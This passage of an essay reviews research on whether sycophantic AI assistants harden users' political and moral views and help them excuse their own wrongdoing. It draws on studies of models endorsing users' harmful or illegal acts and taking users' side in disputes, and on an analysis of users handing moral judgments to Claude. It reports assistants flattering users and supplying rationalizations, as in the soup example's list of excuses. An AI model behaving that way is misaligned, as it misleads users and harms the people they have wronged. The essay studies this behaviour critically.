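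*Althea* (2026), a test of an AI fact-checking tool, found a similar problem over time. By a follow-up session, the accuracy of people who had used the tool had fallen 17 to 19 percentage points more than a control group's. People who had searched for themselves gained 10 points relative to the control group, but fewer than half of them returned for the follow-up, compared with about 70% of the others, and those who returned may have been the most motivated.

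Users' own reports cannot show whether they have learned anything. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a chatbot that helps voters compare parties mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better, with a median answer of 5 out of 7. The illusion of understanding would produce the same feeling, so only a test of their knowledge could show whether they were right.

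### Two requests about one policy

The man could ask the assistant to explain how a meat tax would work, or to explain why he is right to oppose it. These requests should have different effects. The effects also depend on whether he does the explaining himself.

| | He writes the answer himself | The assistant writes it |
|---|---|---|
| How the tax would work | He claims to understand it less, but his view probably stays as extreme | He claims to understand it more, and his view becomes more moderate if the trade-offs are new to him |
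| Why he is right to oppose it | His view stays the same or strengthens | His view strengthens if the reasons are new to him, and he may also think he understands the tax better |

The left-hand column is based on the experiments on policies. The right-hand column is a prediction, although its lower half has some support because Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts affected people's attitudes.

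The second request may also spare people the smaller embarrassment of having no reasons to give. In Fernbach and colleagues' second experiment, claimed understanding fell slightly among people asked to list reasons, because some of them could not think of any. An assistant would have given them several reasons, but not the skill to use them.

How the man words his request may matter less if the assistant already knows his opinion. Fu and colleagues found that models leave out one side's facts or arguments more often when the user has stated a view. If he first complained about the tax and then asked a neutral question about how it works, the assistant could dwell on its costs to farmers and omit its benefits. He would then have a rationalization he had not requested, and he would probably mistake it for a plain description of the policy.

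Researchers could test these predictions by randomly assigning people to one of the four cases in the table. They would measure people's views and claimed understanding before and after, then have everyone explain the policy without help. If people who had read the assistant's account of the mechanism became more moderate and could still explain the mechanism a week later, the account would have taught them something. If they felt well informed but explained it no better than people who had read nothing, the assistant would have given them only an illusion of understanding.

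## Whether agreement counts for more when AI seems neutral

Suppose the man with the vegetarian sister asks a friend who also eats meat whether eating it is wrong, and the friend says no. He learns very little, because the friend likes him, has the same habits and doesn't want to spoil the evening. Most people allow for this when someone close to them agrees. An assistant has no friendship to protect, so he may treat its agreement as independent confirmation. The second premise of the argument for entrenchment requires people to see an assistant's agreement in something like this way, because agreement they dismiss as politeness gives them no reason to feel surer.

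### Three beliefs about a neutral machine

Someone who calls an assistant neutral may believe that it has no stake in the answer, that it is well informed, or that it would give everyone the same answer. The first two beliefs are reasonable. The assistant gains nothing if the man goes on eating meat, although its developer gains if he comes back tomorrow, and it has learned from more writing on the subject than anyone could read. But if it is sycophantic, the third belief is false, and its agreement is much weaker evidence than he thinks. Even a perfect reasoner would become too confident if he mistakenly believed that the assistant would give everyone the same answer.

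The mistake is hard to discover, because people see only their own conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives its short answer in the headline, "Depends on who's asking!" Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the American midterm elections. The participants asked their own accounts the same questions about candidates and voting, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

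### How neutral people think AI is

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, gave people an argument against their own view of universal healthcare and varied only whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or a healthcare expert. People who thought ChatGPT had written it rated the author as less biased (4.21 against 5.06 for the expert), less intent on persuading them (5.26 against 6.54) and better informed (6.35 against 5.82). ChatGPT's score for persuasive intent was only a fifth lower than the expert's, so people still thought it had some motive. None of the ratings measured whether people thought ChatGPT would have told someone else the opposite.

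In *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection*, 284 people chose whom to consult on political fact-checking questions, with a reward for accuracy. They preferred AI to supporters of the opposing party by 0.47 SD and to supporters of their own by 0.23 SD, although they recognised that all the sources were equally competent. Their preference for AI over their own side suggests that people discount what fellow partisans tell them. Similarly, one interview participant in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), which examines how LGBTQ+ people use AI for personal advice, wanted "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot" instead of a person who might be biased.

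Before ChatGPT existed, communication researchers had described the *machine heuristic*, a mental shortcut by which people assume that whatever a machine produces has typical machine qualities, such as objectivity. The idea comes from research on automated news recommendations. In later studies, Republicans rated fact-checks credited to AI as less biased than those credited to people. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) doubt that the shortcut still applies to chatbots, because disappointing experiences and bad press may have changed what people expect of them.

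Surveys suggest that many people doubt AI is neutral. In Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* (2025), 39% of 1,000 people said that generative AI is not a neutral tool, 35% said it is, and the rest were unsure. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, asked 2,011 Americans to evaluate news stories from different sources. Participants trusted news attributed to AI as little as news from the other side's outlets, and strongly preferred outlets on their own side. This seems to contradict the fact-checking experiment, but people paid for correct answers may want a different source from people choosing what to read.

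Averages across the whole population may also mislead, because an agreeable assistant can affect only its users, who trust it more than non-users do. According to the Reuters Institute, only 20% of people worldwide trusted news from AI chatbots in 2026, but 44% of those who used chatbots did, compared with 17% of those who did not. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study even judged sycophantic chatbots unbiased.

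A reputation for political slant does not necessarily protect people from flattery. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT biased against their party. A conservative who thinks this may take ChatGPT's agreement with him about immigration as an admission from an opponent, and find it more convincing than agreement from a neutral source. Expecting a chatbot to lean left with everyone leaves a person no better prepared for one that adjusts its answers to suit each user.

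### History summaries that shifted opinions

People can absorb a slant from text that doesn't look like an argument. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's accounts. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had prompted either neutrally or to take a liberal or conservative perspective. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

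| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, neutral request | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

People who read the summary from the neutral request therefore held opinions slightly to the left of those who read Wikipedia's, by 0.14 SD. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers deliberately chose little-known events. Karell told Dolan that famous ones, such as the September 11 attacks, would probably have produced no effect. The experiment can't show that people trusted the summaries because AI had written them, since the researchers did not vary the supposed author separately from the text.

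The summaries with a deliberate slant are more relevant to entrenchment, because a default that leans the same way for everyone should not drive people apart. Compared with Wikipedia, the liberal version moved liberals 0.205 points to the left and conservatives 0.190. The conservative version moved conservatives 0.173 points to the right and had no detectable effect on liberals. The gap between the two groups would hardly change if everyone read the liberal version, but it would grow by about 0.38 points if each group read the version that matched its politics. An assistant that guessed its users' politics and framed its answers to suit them could widen the gap this way without praising anyone or stating anything false.

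### What warnings change

If AI persuades people partly because they think it is neutral, telling them it isn't should make it less persuasive. Researchers have tested several such warnings, most of them on people talking to a chatbot that was meant to change their minds.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. A chatbot discussed housing policy or one of 15 other political topics with each person, and argued against the person's view unless it was near the middle of the scale. Some people first read a short warning that developers and users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. Without the warning, opinions moved about 8.4 points out of 100 in the chatbot's direction. The warning reduced this movement by 48%, with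 a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no clear further difference.

The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than the measured 48%. The chatbot mostly pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and some of them would have moved that way anyway through regression to the mean, which a warning cannot prevent.

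*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested two kinds of disclosure on 1,500 British adults. One was a prominent label, modelled on the European Union's transparency rules, that identified the content as coming from AI. The other added the chatbot's instructions to that label, including the policy it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. Opinions moved 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably failed because people learned nothing new from it. At least 98% of each group, including the one without a label, knew that they had talked to AI.

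DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some people first read that AI systems may show bias despite their makers' efforts to prevent it. Others read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and some of them also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

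The table compares these warnings with the one about sycophancy that Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

| What people learned about the chatbot | What it did | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| It is AI | Argued for a policy | None detectable |
| It may be biased, despite its makers' efforts | Corrected a misconception | None detectable |
| It may be biased against their party | Corrected a misconception | 23% to 28% less persuasion |
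| Models can have instructions to persuade and may select evidence | Usually argued against their view | 48% less persuasion |
| It has instructions to persuade them | Argued for a policy | About half as much persuasion |
| It may agree with them even when they are wrong | Took their side in a personal conflict | No reliable change in how far they felt in the right |

Perceived motive seems to matter most. A vague statement that AI may be biased did little to make people resist, but telling them that the chatbot was meant to change their minds, or might favour the other party, did more. But most of the effect remained even after DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning, so perceived neutrality can explain only part of AI's persuasive power.

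The warning about sycophancy is the exception, perhaps because the other warnings worked by getting people to argue back. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's instructions, people produced more counterarguments, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning made people write and argue more. But someone whose own behaviour the chatbot is defending has little wish to argue with it.

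Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other reasons. Their warnings left people feeling just as well understood by the chatbot as before, and people tend to think that a bias affects others more than themselves. The difference could also come from the subject, since a quarrel with a friend is more personal than housing policy. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result for political discussions, so the subject probably isn't the whole explanation.

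If this pattern holds, general warnings about biased AI could make entrenchment worse, because people who believed them would dismiss the assistant's objections but still enjoy its agreement.

### Whether a neutral source makes disagreement easier to accept

If an assistant's reputation for neutrality gives weight to its agreement, it should also give weight to its objections. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, among people who strongly held a misconception, 34.4% of those who had read no warning abandoned it, compared with 22.1% of those who had read the strongest warning. Lu and colleagues found that people were more willing to hear and share opposing arguments about gun control when they thought AI rather than an advocacy group had written them. They also felt slightly warmer towards people on the other side (40.5 against 36.0 on a feeling thermometer). But people who are willing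 to listen may not change their minds, and Lu and colleagues call their evidence on attitude change preliminary.

Experiments that measured attitude change have not found this advantage for AI. For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans identical messages about unfamiliar policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Support moved by an average of 9.74 points, whether the messages were attributed to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or no one. People may like advice less when they think it comes from AI, as they did in *Me vs. the machine?*, but that doesn't always make a message less persuasive.

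Ballot and colleagues found the reverse of what the machine heuristic predicts. People who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory debated it with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 percentage points among those who knew they were talking to AI, and by about 13 among those who thought their opponent was human. People also considered the supposed human more neutral. The researchers excluded 87 participants who doubted that they were talking to a person. These may have been the most suspicious participants, so the advantage of the human label could be smaller than it appears.

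Neutrality therefore seems to make disagreement easier to accept, but people don't reliably regard AI as the more neutral source. Chatbots can moderate strong opinions even without that advantage. In two experiments with 1,035 people (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), chatbots that argued against participants' most polarized political views made those views less polarized.

The evidence for the second premise is also incomplete. People often fail to discount an assistant's agreement, even after a warning. But the comparisons of AI and human sources used messages that challenged people's views or concerned unfamiliar policies, so they do not show that agreement from an assistant convinces people more than the same agreement from a friend.

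Even if it does, greater trust could move people in either direction. In the earlier example, two people at +2 and −2 hear answers of +1 and −1. If they trust the assistant enough to move halfway towards its answers instead of a quarter of the way, they end 3 points apart instead of 3.5. If the assistant had answered +3 and −3, the same extra trust would have widened the gap to 5 instead of 4.5. Ordinary assistants are usually more moderate than users with strong views, so trust in them should on balance bring people's positions closer together. The danger is greater when someone asks for the best case for their own side and forgets that the assistant would have written the opposite case for someone else.

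## Justifying one's own wrongdoing with AI's help

So far the man with the vegetarian sister has wanted support for an opinion, but he might also want support for something he has done. Suppose he makes her a soup with chicken stock, tells her it is vegetarian, and later describes the evening to an assistant because the lie bothers him. He still believes that lying is wrong, but he wants to know whether this particular lie was so bad.

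### Eight mechanisms and five techniques

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *moral disengagement* for the mental steps by which people excuse conduct that breaks their own standards. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he argues that people usually avoid doing what they think is wrong because they expect to condemn themselves for it, and he describes eight mechanisms that can switch off this self-condemnation.

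Bandura describes eight ways people justify their own wrongdoing. They can change how they see the act by giving it a moral purpose, using a milder word for it or comparing it with something worse. They can reduce their own part in it by shifting responsibility to an authority or spreading it across a group. They can also ignore or play down the consequences, blame the victim, or regard the victim as less than human. Bandura thinks changing how one sees the act is the most powerful method, because someone who has found a moral purpose for a harmful act may even take pride in it.

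The American sociologists Sykes and Matza had drawn up a similar list four decades earlier, in *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), to explain juvenile crime. *Who Assuages Feelings of Guilt?* (Ljubičić, Ignjatović and Ilić, 2018) calls the two sets of concepts "almost identical". Sykes and Matza concluded that young offenders mostly accept society's rules but stretch the exceptions, much as a defendant might plead necessity or self-defence. They rejected the view that offenders live by an inverted moral code, because many felt guilty, admired honest people and would not steal from their friends, which would be odd if they thought stealing was right. They identified five ways of stretching the exceptions, and an assistant could give the man an example of each.

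| Technique | What it amounts to | What an assistant could tell the man |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | I couldn't help it | The shop had run out of vegetable stock and his guests were due in an hour |
| Denial of injury | Nobody got hurt | His sister enjoyed the soup, and one stock cube makes no difference to any chicken |
| Denial of the victim | She had it coming | She criticises his food at every family meal |
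| Condemnation of the condemners | My critics are no better | She wears leather boots |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | I did it for someone else | He wanted their mother to have one dinner without an argument |

Every statement in the last column could be true, so together they make the kind of plausible case that Kunda thought people need. The man might think of one or two himself, but the assistant could give him all five in seconds. All five leave out the fact that his sister relied on him to tell her what was in the bowl.

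The assistant could help the man justify himself in other ways on Bandura's list. It might describe the lie as "keeping the peace", or remark that plenty of restaurants are careless about stock. The man could also treat the assistant as an authority and shift responsibility to it, telling himself that he described the whole situation and it raised no objection.

### Excuses found before and after the act

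The man could have consulted the assistant before he cooked. An excuse found beforehand may lead someone to do what guilt would otherwise have prevented. Even an excuse found afterwards protects his opinion of himself and may stop him from apologising.

Sykes and Matza's main contribution was to argue that rationalizations often come before an offence and make it possible, though people usually think of them as coming afterwards. Their evidence was thin, as they acknowledged, and consisted largely of the impressions of people who worked with young offenders. The order is also hard to establish from interviews, because an offender who gives an excuse after his arrest may have had it before the offence or thought of it later. Researchers have nevertheless applied the idea well beyond juvenile crime, and the review *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* mentions fraud and embezzlement.

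Bandura cites some experimental support. In a 1975 study by Diener and colleagues, people behaved more cruelly when aggressive acts had harmless-sounding names. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, people gave increasingly severe punishments when the experimenter ordered them to and said he took full responsibility. In both cases, the words that weakened people's self-restraint came before the act. An AI assistant lacks the authority of a scientist in the room, so its influence may be weaker, but people can consult it privately before doing almost anything.

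An excuse made after one wrong can also serve as the excuse for the next. If the man decides after the dinner that the lie was harmless, he already has an excuse to lie again when his sister next visits.

### How often models side with the wrongdoer

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues measured how readily AI assistants approve of what users have done or plan to do. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on three sets of messages. The first contained requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional advice columnists had already answered. The second came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and included only posts where the verdict had gone against the writer. The third contained statements about harmful or illegal acts, such as lying about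 when one had posted documents or pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

| Messages | Endorsement by people | Average endorsement by the models |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 disputes in which readers blamed the writer | 0%, because of how the researchers chose the posts | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or illegal acts | No comparison | 47% |

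The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which is a difference in percentage points. For the requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 87% of the time and people did so 39% of the time. That is a gap of 48 points, and the models' rate is more than twice the human one. Reading the headline as a relative increase understates the difference, since 49% more than 39% is only 58%. The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47 from the three collections, although the last had no human figure to subtract.

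In one of the disputes, a group had left its rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply was that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and shifted responsibility to the park by calling it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

The figure of 51% for these disputes is weak evidence that the models were lenient. They had to choose between two verdicts, and the writer was at fault in every post, so a model answering at random would have sided with the writer half the time. To tell leniency from poor judgment, we would also need to know how often the models blamed writers whom readers had cleared. When Cheng and colleagues let the models answer these posts freely, the rate was 56%, which is only slightly better evidence. The results for advice requests are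 more convincing because models and people answered the same questions.

The other two percentages exclude replies that took no explicit position, which were the majority. GPT-5 explicitly endorsed 284 of the harmful acts and explicitly rejected 218, an endorsement rate of 57%. But it took no clear position in 92% of its replies, so it endorsed the act in only about 4% of all cases. Counting every reply also lowers the rates for advice, though nine of the 11 models still explicitly endorsed the user's action more often than people did. A reply can still help the user do wrong without taking an explicit position, as it would if the man asked how to answer his sister's questions about the soup and the assistant suggested a smooth reply.

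The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer in one of four disputes where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In one dispute, a man announces his wife's pregnancy to his family at his brother's house, three weeks after the brother's wife miscarried. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply, which took the writer's side, or a reply that blamed the writer.

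In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half of the participants, and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for the other half.

Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing something about themselves. The table compares the people who got agreement with those who got blame.

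| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own past conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Of those whose adviser had blamed them, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose adviser had agreed with them.

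The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew the background and had already made up their minds. It is also less certain that these people were wrong, because the researchers had asked for low-stakes conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side. Neither feeling more justified nor being ready to apologise was therefore clearly the right response.

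The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply. Replies that sounded like a close friend had much the same effect as replies that sounded like a machine on how justified people felt and how willing they were to make amends. The verdict evidently mattered more than its warmth, as in the experiments on political attitudes.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from AI. This tests whether agreement affects people more when they think it comes from a machine, a question the studies of perceived neutrality left open. People trusted the supposed human more and thought the reply better, but the label made no detectable difference to how strongly agreement affected them. The supposed human was a stranger, so the result doesn't show how an assistant compares with a friend. Whichever label they had seen, people who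 considered their adviser more objective were more strongly affected by its agreement. This is only a correlation, and people may call an adviser objective because they find its verdict convincing.

The preference for the agreeing adviser was fairly modest. People rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and reported 6% to 9% more trust in it. In the two experiments without a human label, they were also 13% more inclined to return with similar questions.

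In the live conversations, the agreeing model mentioned how the other person might see things in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the blaming model did. Leaving out the other person's view resembles a technique of neutralization. Sykes and Matza observed that guilt weakens when the victim is absent or abstract. An assistant can produce the same effect without criticising the victim, by discussing only the user's feelings and reasons.

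#### The missing middle

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin objects to both of the study's comparisons. The human advice came mostly from anonymous strangers on the internet or professional columnists, but someone who has quarrelled with a relative is more likely to talk to a spouse or a friend, who may be at least as flattering as a chatbot. The live experiment compared the agreeable AI with one instructed to condemn the user, which hardly anyone would choose to consult. Tappin concludes that the study cannot show whether sycophantic AI does harm compared with what people would otherwise have done.

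After discussing their own conflict, people with the agreeing AI rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7, and people with the blaming AI at about 4.2. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from agreement and how much from blame. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval, so a neutral assistant may be hard to build, but a group that had no conversation would have avoided this problem.

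Tappin accepts that the study is well designed to compare the effects of more and less sycophantic AI. The study shows that the side an assistant takes can change how people judge their own behaviour, even in a conflict they remember and care about. Developers can therefore influence whether users feel they owe someone an apology. The version instructed to agree also endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial products did at the time. The researchers checked this by having the ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 reply at each point in the same conversations.

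All three experiments concerned things that people had already done or imagined having done, so they are evidence about excuses made afterwards, including how those excuses affect the decision to apologise. They do not test whether an assistant's approval makes people more likely to do wrong in the first place. Researchers could test that by giving people a chance to keep money they had promised to share and having a random half discuss the decision with an assistant first.

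### How often people hand over moral judgments

Experiments show what can happen when an assistant judges users, but not how often users ask it to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such requests and other kinds of dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models classify and summarise the conversations. In a validation test, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

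One of Anthropic's categories covers conversations in which users delegate moral judgments to the assistant, which it estimates at roughly 2% of all conversations. In mild cases (about 1 in 70 conversations), a user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion on a question of values. In moderate cases (about 1 in 210), the user treats the assistant as the arbiter of right and wrong, with requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person". In severe cases (about 1 in 2,100), the user systematically relies on it for moral judgment.

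For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative assumption, the severe rate would mean about 48,000 severe cases a day. Many of the sampled conversations were about software, where questions of right and wrong seldom come up. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk to users' values, beliefs or actions.

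The moderate and severe cases most often involved judgments of people in the user's life, and next most often judgments of whether the user had acted rightly. Users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "did I handle it correctly", and rarely disputed the answer. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", and in some disputes it divided the blame by percentage. One group of users relied on Claude's descriptions to justify increasingly aggressive action against neighbours, relatives and business opponents. This is close to what Bandura calls attribution of blame and Sykes and Matza call denial of the victim. In these cases, users could excuse what they were about to do as well as what they had already done.

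These figures count all the judgments that users left to the assistant, including any in which it told users they were wrong, so they don't measure how often it excused wrongdoing. The summaries suggest that Claude often sided with the person asking, but they describe only selected groups of conversations.

In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a moral judgment at odds with their own values. Their method could detect such a case only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and someone whose sense of right and wrong has shifted may not feel any. They did find users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. One complaint was "you made me do stupid things", which also shifts responsibility to the assistant.

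In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk to users' values received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user's values or actions had been distorted. Most conversations about moral judgments stayed at the same level instead of escalating, so users seem to have sought repeated reassurance about one situation more than support for increasingly bold claims.

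### Whether excuses turn into principles

Both theories of self-excuse suggest that the man could excuse what he did with the soup without changing his moral views, since people who excuse breaking a rule usually still believe in it. He would presumably still say that it is wrong to lie to people about their food, and would be angry if a waiter lied to him about his. If this is the usual pattern, an assistant that supplies excuses may make people behave worse, or apologise less, without hardening their general moral views.

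Excuses could still affect those views. A person who repeatedly makes the same exception may come to regard it as the rule, so that lying to keep the peace becomes acceptable in general. Sykes and Matza also noticed that condemning one's critics, which may begin as a defence against one punishment, can harden into a bitter cynicism about society, such as the belief that all police are corrupt and all teachers unfair.

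When conduct is habitual and widely shared, a person's excuse for it may be the same as their moral opinion about it. The man has one lie to explain, but he eats meat every day, as do most people he knows. If eating meat troubles him, the essay on nutrition and pasture that he requested earlier both excuses his own behaviour and defends a general moral view. Bandura makes the related point that ordinary, decent people have often committed violence in the name of religious or national causes. When many people need to excuse the same conduct, their reasons can become a public doctrine, which an assistant could help maintain by helping each of them privately with their excuses.

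Guilt can also make people reconsider their views. If the man felt bad enough about the soup, he might ask his sister why the stock mattered so much to her, and learn some of her reasons for not eating animals. If an excuse ended his discomfort, he would lose that chance to change his mind, even if the excuse had nothing to do with the ethics of meat.

The evidence for these effects is missing. Cheng and colleagues asked people about a single conflict straight after a single conversation, and Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to the next. In a better test, people would first rate how wrong they consider various kinds of behaviour, such as reading a partner's messages or leaving a relative off a guest list. Those who had done one of these things would then discuss it with a sycophantic assistant, an ordinary assistant, a friend or nobody. Some weeks later,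 they would judge strangers who had done the same. If the sycophantic assistant made people more lenient towards the strangers as well as themselves, excusing their own behaviour would have begun to change their principles.

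## Whether AI adds to an already large supply of rationalizations

The man who eats meat could have found a defence of it without an assistant. Farming magazines, food writers and many strangers online offer one for free. The fourth premise of the argument for entrenchment is that an assistant hardens views more than the friends, newspapers, search engines or private reflection it replaces. If people already have all the justifications they can use, that is unlikely, however well the assistant writes.

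### A market in reasons

In *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Williams explains why ready-made justifications are so common. He observes that people often want to hold a belief for reasons unrelated to its truth. For example, it may comfort them or show their friends that they are loyal to the group. But nobody can choose to believe something just because it would be useful, and no sum of money could make a person believe that the moon is made of cheese. People need reasons that seem to support the belief, which is the limit Kunda described.

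Psychologists usually assume that each person finds these reasons alone. Williams argues that when many people want the same belief, a few can benefit by finding reasons for all of them. Audiences reward them with subscriptions, attention that media companies sell to advertisers, or admiration. Because audiences can go elsewhere, pundits and media companies compete to provide the best reasons while asking the least in return. They rarely need to lie. Readers can't justify a belief with a claim they know is false, so partisan media mostly select and frame true information, as a defence lawyer does.

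Demand for rationalizations rises when a belief comes under attack. If historians publish new evidence of a country's past crimes, its nationalists become more eager for a reply, and more writers find it worthwhile to supply one.

Williams calls his account speculative, but American news media fit it fairly well. He cites a 2010 study in which Gentzkow and Shapiro found that the slant of newspapers followed their readers' politics rather than their owners'. Fox News, which targeted conservatives, increased its regular audience by about half between 2000 and 2004, while other cable news channels did not grow. Williams acknowledges that people may also choose media that share their politics because they consider them more reliable. He replies that partisans will even pay to avoid the other side's arguments, which someone looking for the truth would have little reason to do.

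He also distinguishes beliefs people want from beliefs they happen to hold. Republican voters largely accepted their party's new positions on trade and foreign policy under Donald Trump, while right-wing media kept arguing that the Democrats were a threat. If partisans mainly want to believe that their own side deserves to win, an assistant's essay on tariffs may defend a position they would have readily dropped.

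### The argument from abundance

Sceptics about AI's effect on people's views can draw a good argument from Williams's account. A committed partisan can already find more justifications than he has time to read. AI gives him neither more time nor a reason to trust another source, so it should hardly change how firmly he holds his views.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, make a parallel argument about misinformation. They point out that it is already free and easy to find, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small group, mostly strong partisans and people who distrust institutions, consumes most of it. A larger supply would change this only if many people were looking for misinformation and failing to find it.

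They are no more worried that AI will make misinformation more convincing. Most people would never see the improved version, and AI can improve reliable news as well. People see so much more reliable news than misinformation that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation. On tailoring messages to individuals, they noted that language models held no direct information about their users and that targeted political messages had shown small effects. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, add that the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen.

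This argument is strongest for content that someone else is trying to spread, since the spreader has to win people's attention. A person who asks an assistant for the best case for their own view has already decided to read it. The point about tailoring is also weaker now that assistants can remember their users. But a rationalization need not be false, and selective truths are far more common than fake news. The existing supply is therefore even larger, which strengthens the sceptic's case.

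Williams has mostly sided with the sceptics. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, the host asked whether AI would split people apart by supplying justifications for ever more specialised beliefs. Williams was unsure but not very worried. He said people collect reasons to persuade others and recruit allies, so few want to retreat into a world of their own, and the cult members who do already manage it. He was talking about systems roughly like those of the time, and declined to predict what far more capable ones would do.

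He went further in a March 2026 essay, which Language Log identifies as *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, he argues that chatbots could reverse much of social media's damage by moving people back towards evidence and expertise, though he calls this highly speculative. If he is right, assistants compete with the suppliers of partisan rationalizations more than they add to the supply.

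### What an assistant offers that a pundit can't

AI assistants don't make rationalizations much cheaper, since so much partisan content is already free. They don't save much time on familiar topics either. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), people researching two political topics took about 18 minutes with a chatbot and 20 with a search engine.

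An assistant can, however, fit its arguments to one person's exact opinion, while a columnist has to defend views that many readers share. Someone may think that eating animals is acceptable only if they lived outdoors, and may accept a tax on beef but not on lamb. An assistant will defend that combination, which a columnist is unlikely to do. Nobody knows how much difference this makes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that tailoring an argument to the individual added very little to its persuasiveness, but the models were arguing for positions the researchers had assigned, not for the person's own.

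AI can answer a new objection faster than the writers in Williams's market can. If the man's sister messages him that much grazing land could return to forest, he can paste her message into a chat and have a reply within seconds. On Kunda's account, he might otherwise have failed to find an answer and accepted her point.

The evidence on this is indirect. In the same persuasion research, conversation was more persuasive than a written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. In a conversation, the model can answer objections, but it can also give more information.

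People can privately ask an assistant for rationalizations on subjects that the market hardly covers. Williams remarks that a person who wants to believe he has no drug problem will probably have to find the reasons himself, because only widely shared wishes attract suppliers. An assistant will discuss one man's drinking, or the chicken stock in his sister's soup, without anyone else finding out. Friends also provide this kind of reassurance, but he would have to tell them what he had done.

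An assistant doesn't need an audience, so it can also argue for beliefs that too few people hold to support a pundit. These include the outlandish beliefs that Chandra and colleagues set out to explain, as well as unpopular moral views that may turn out to be right.

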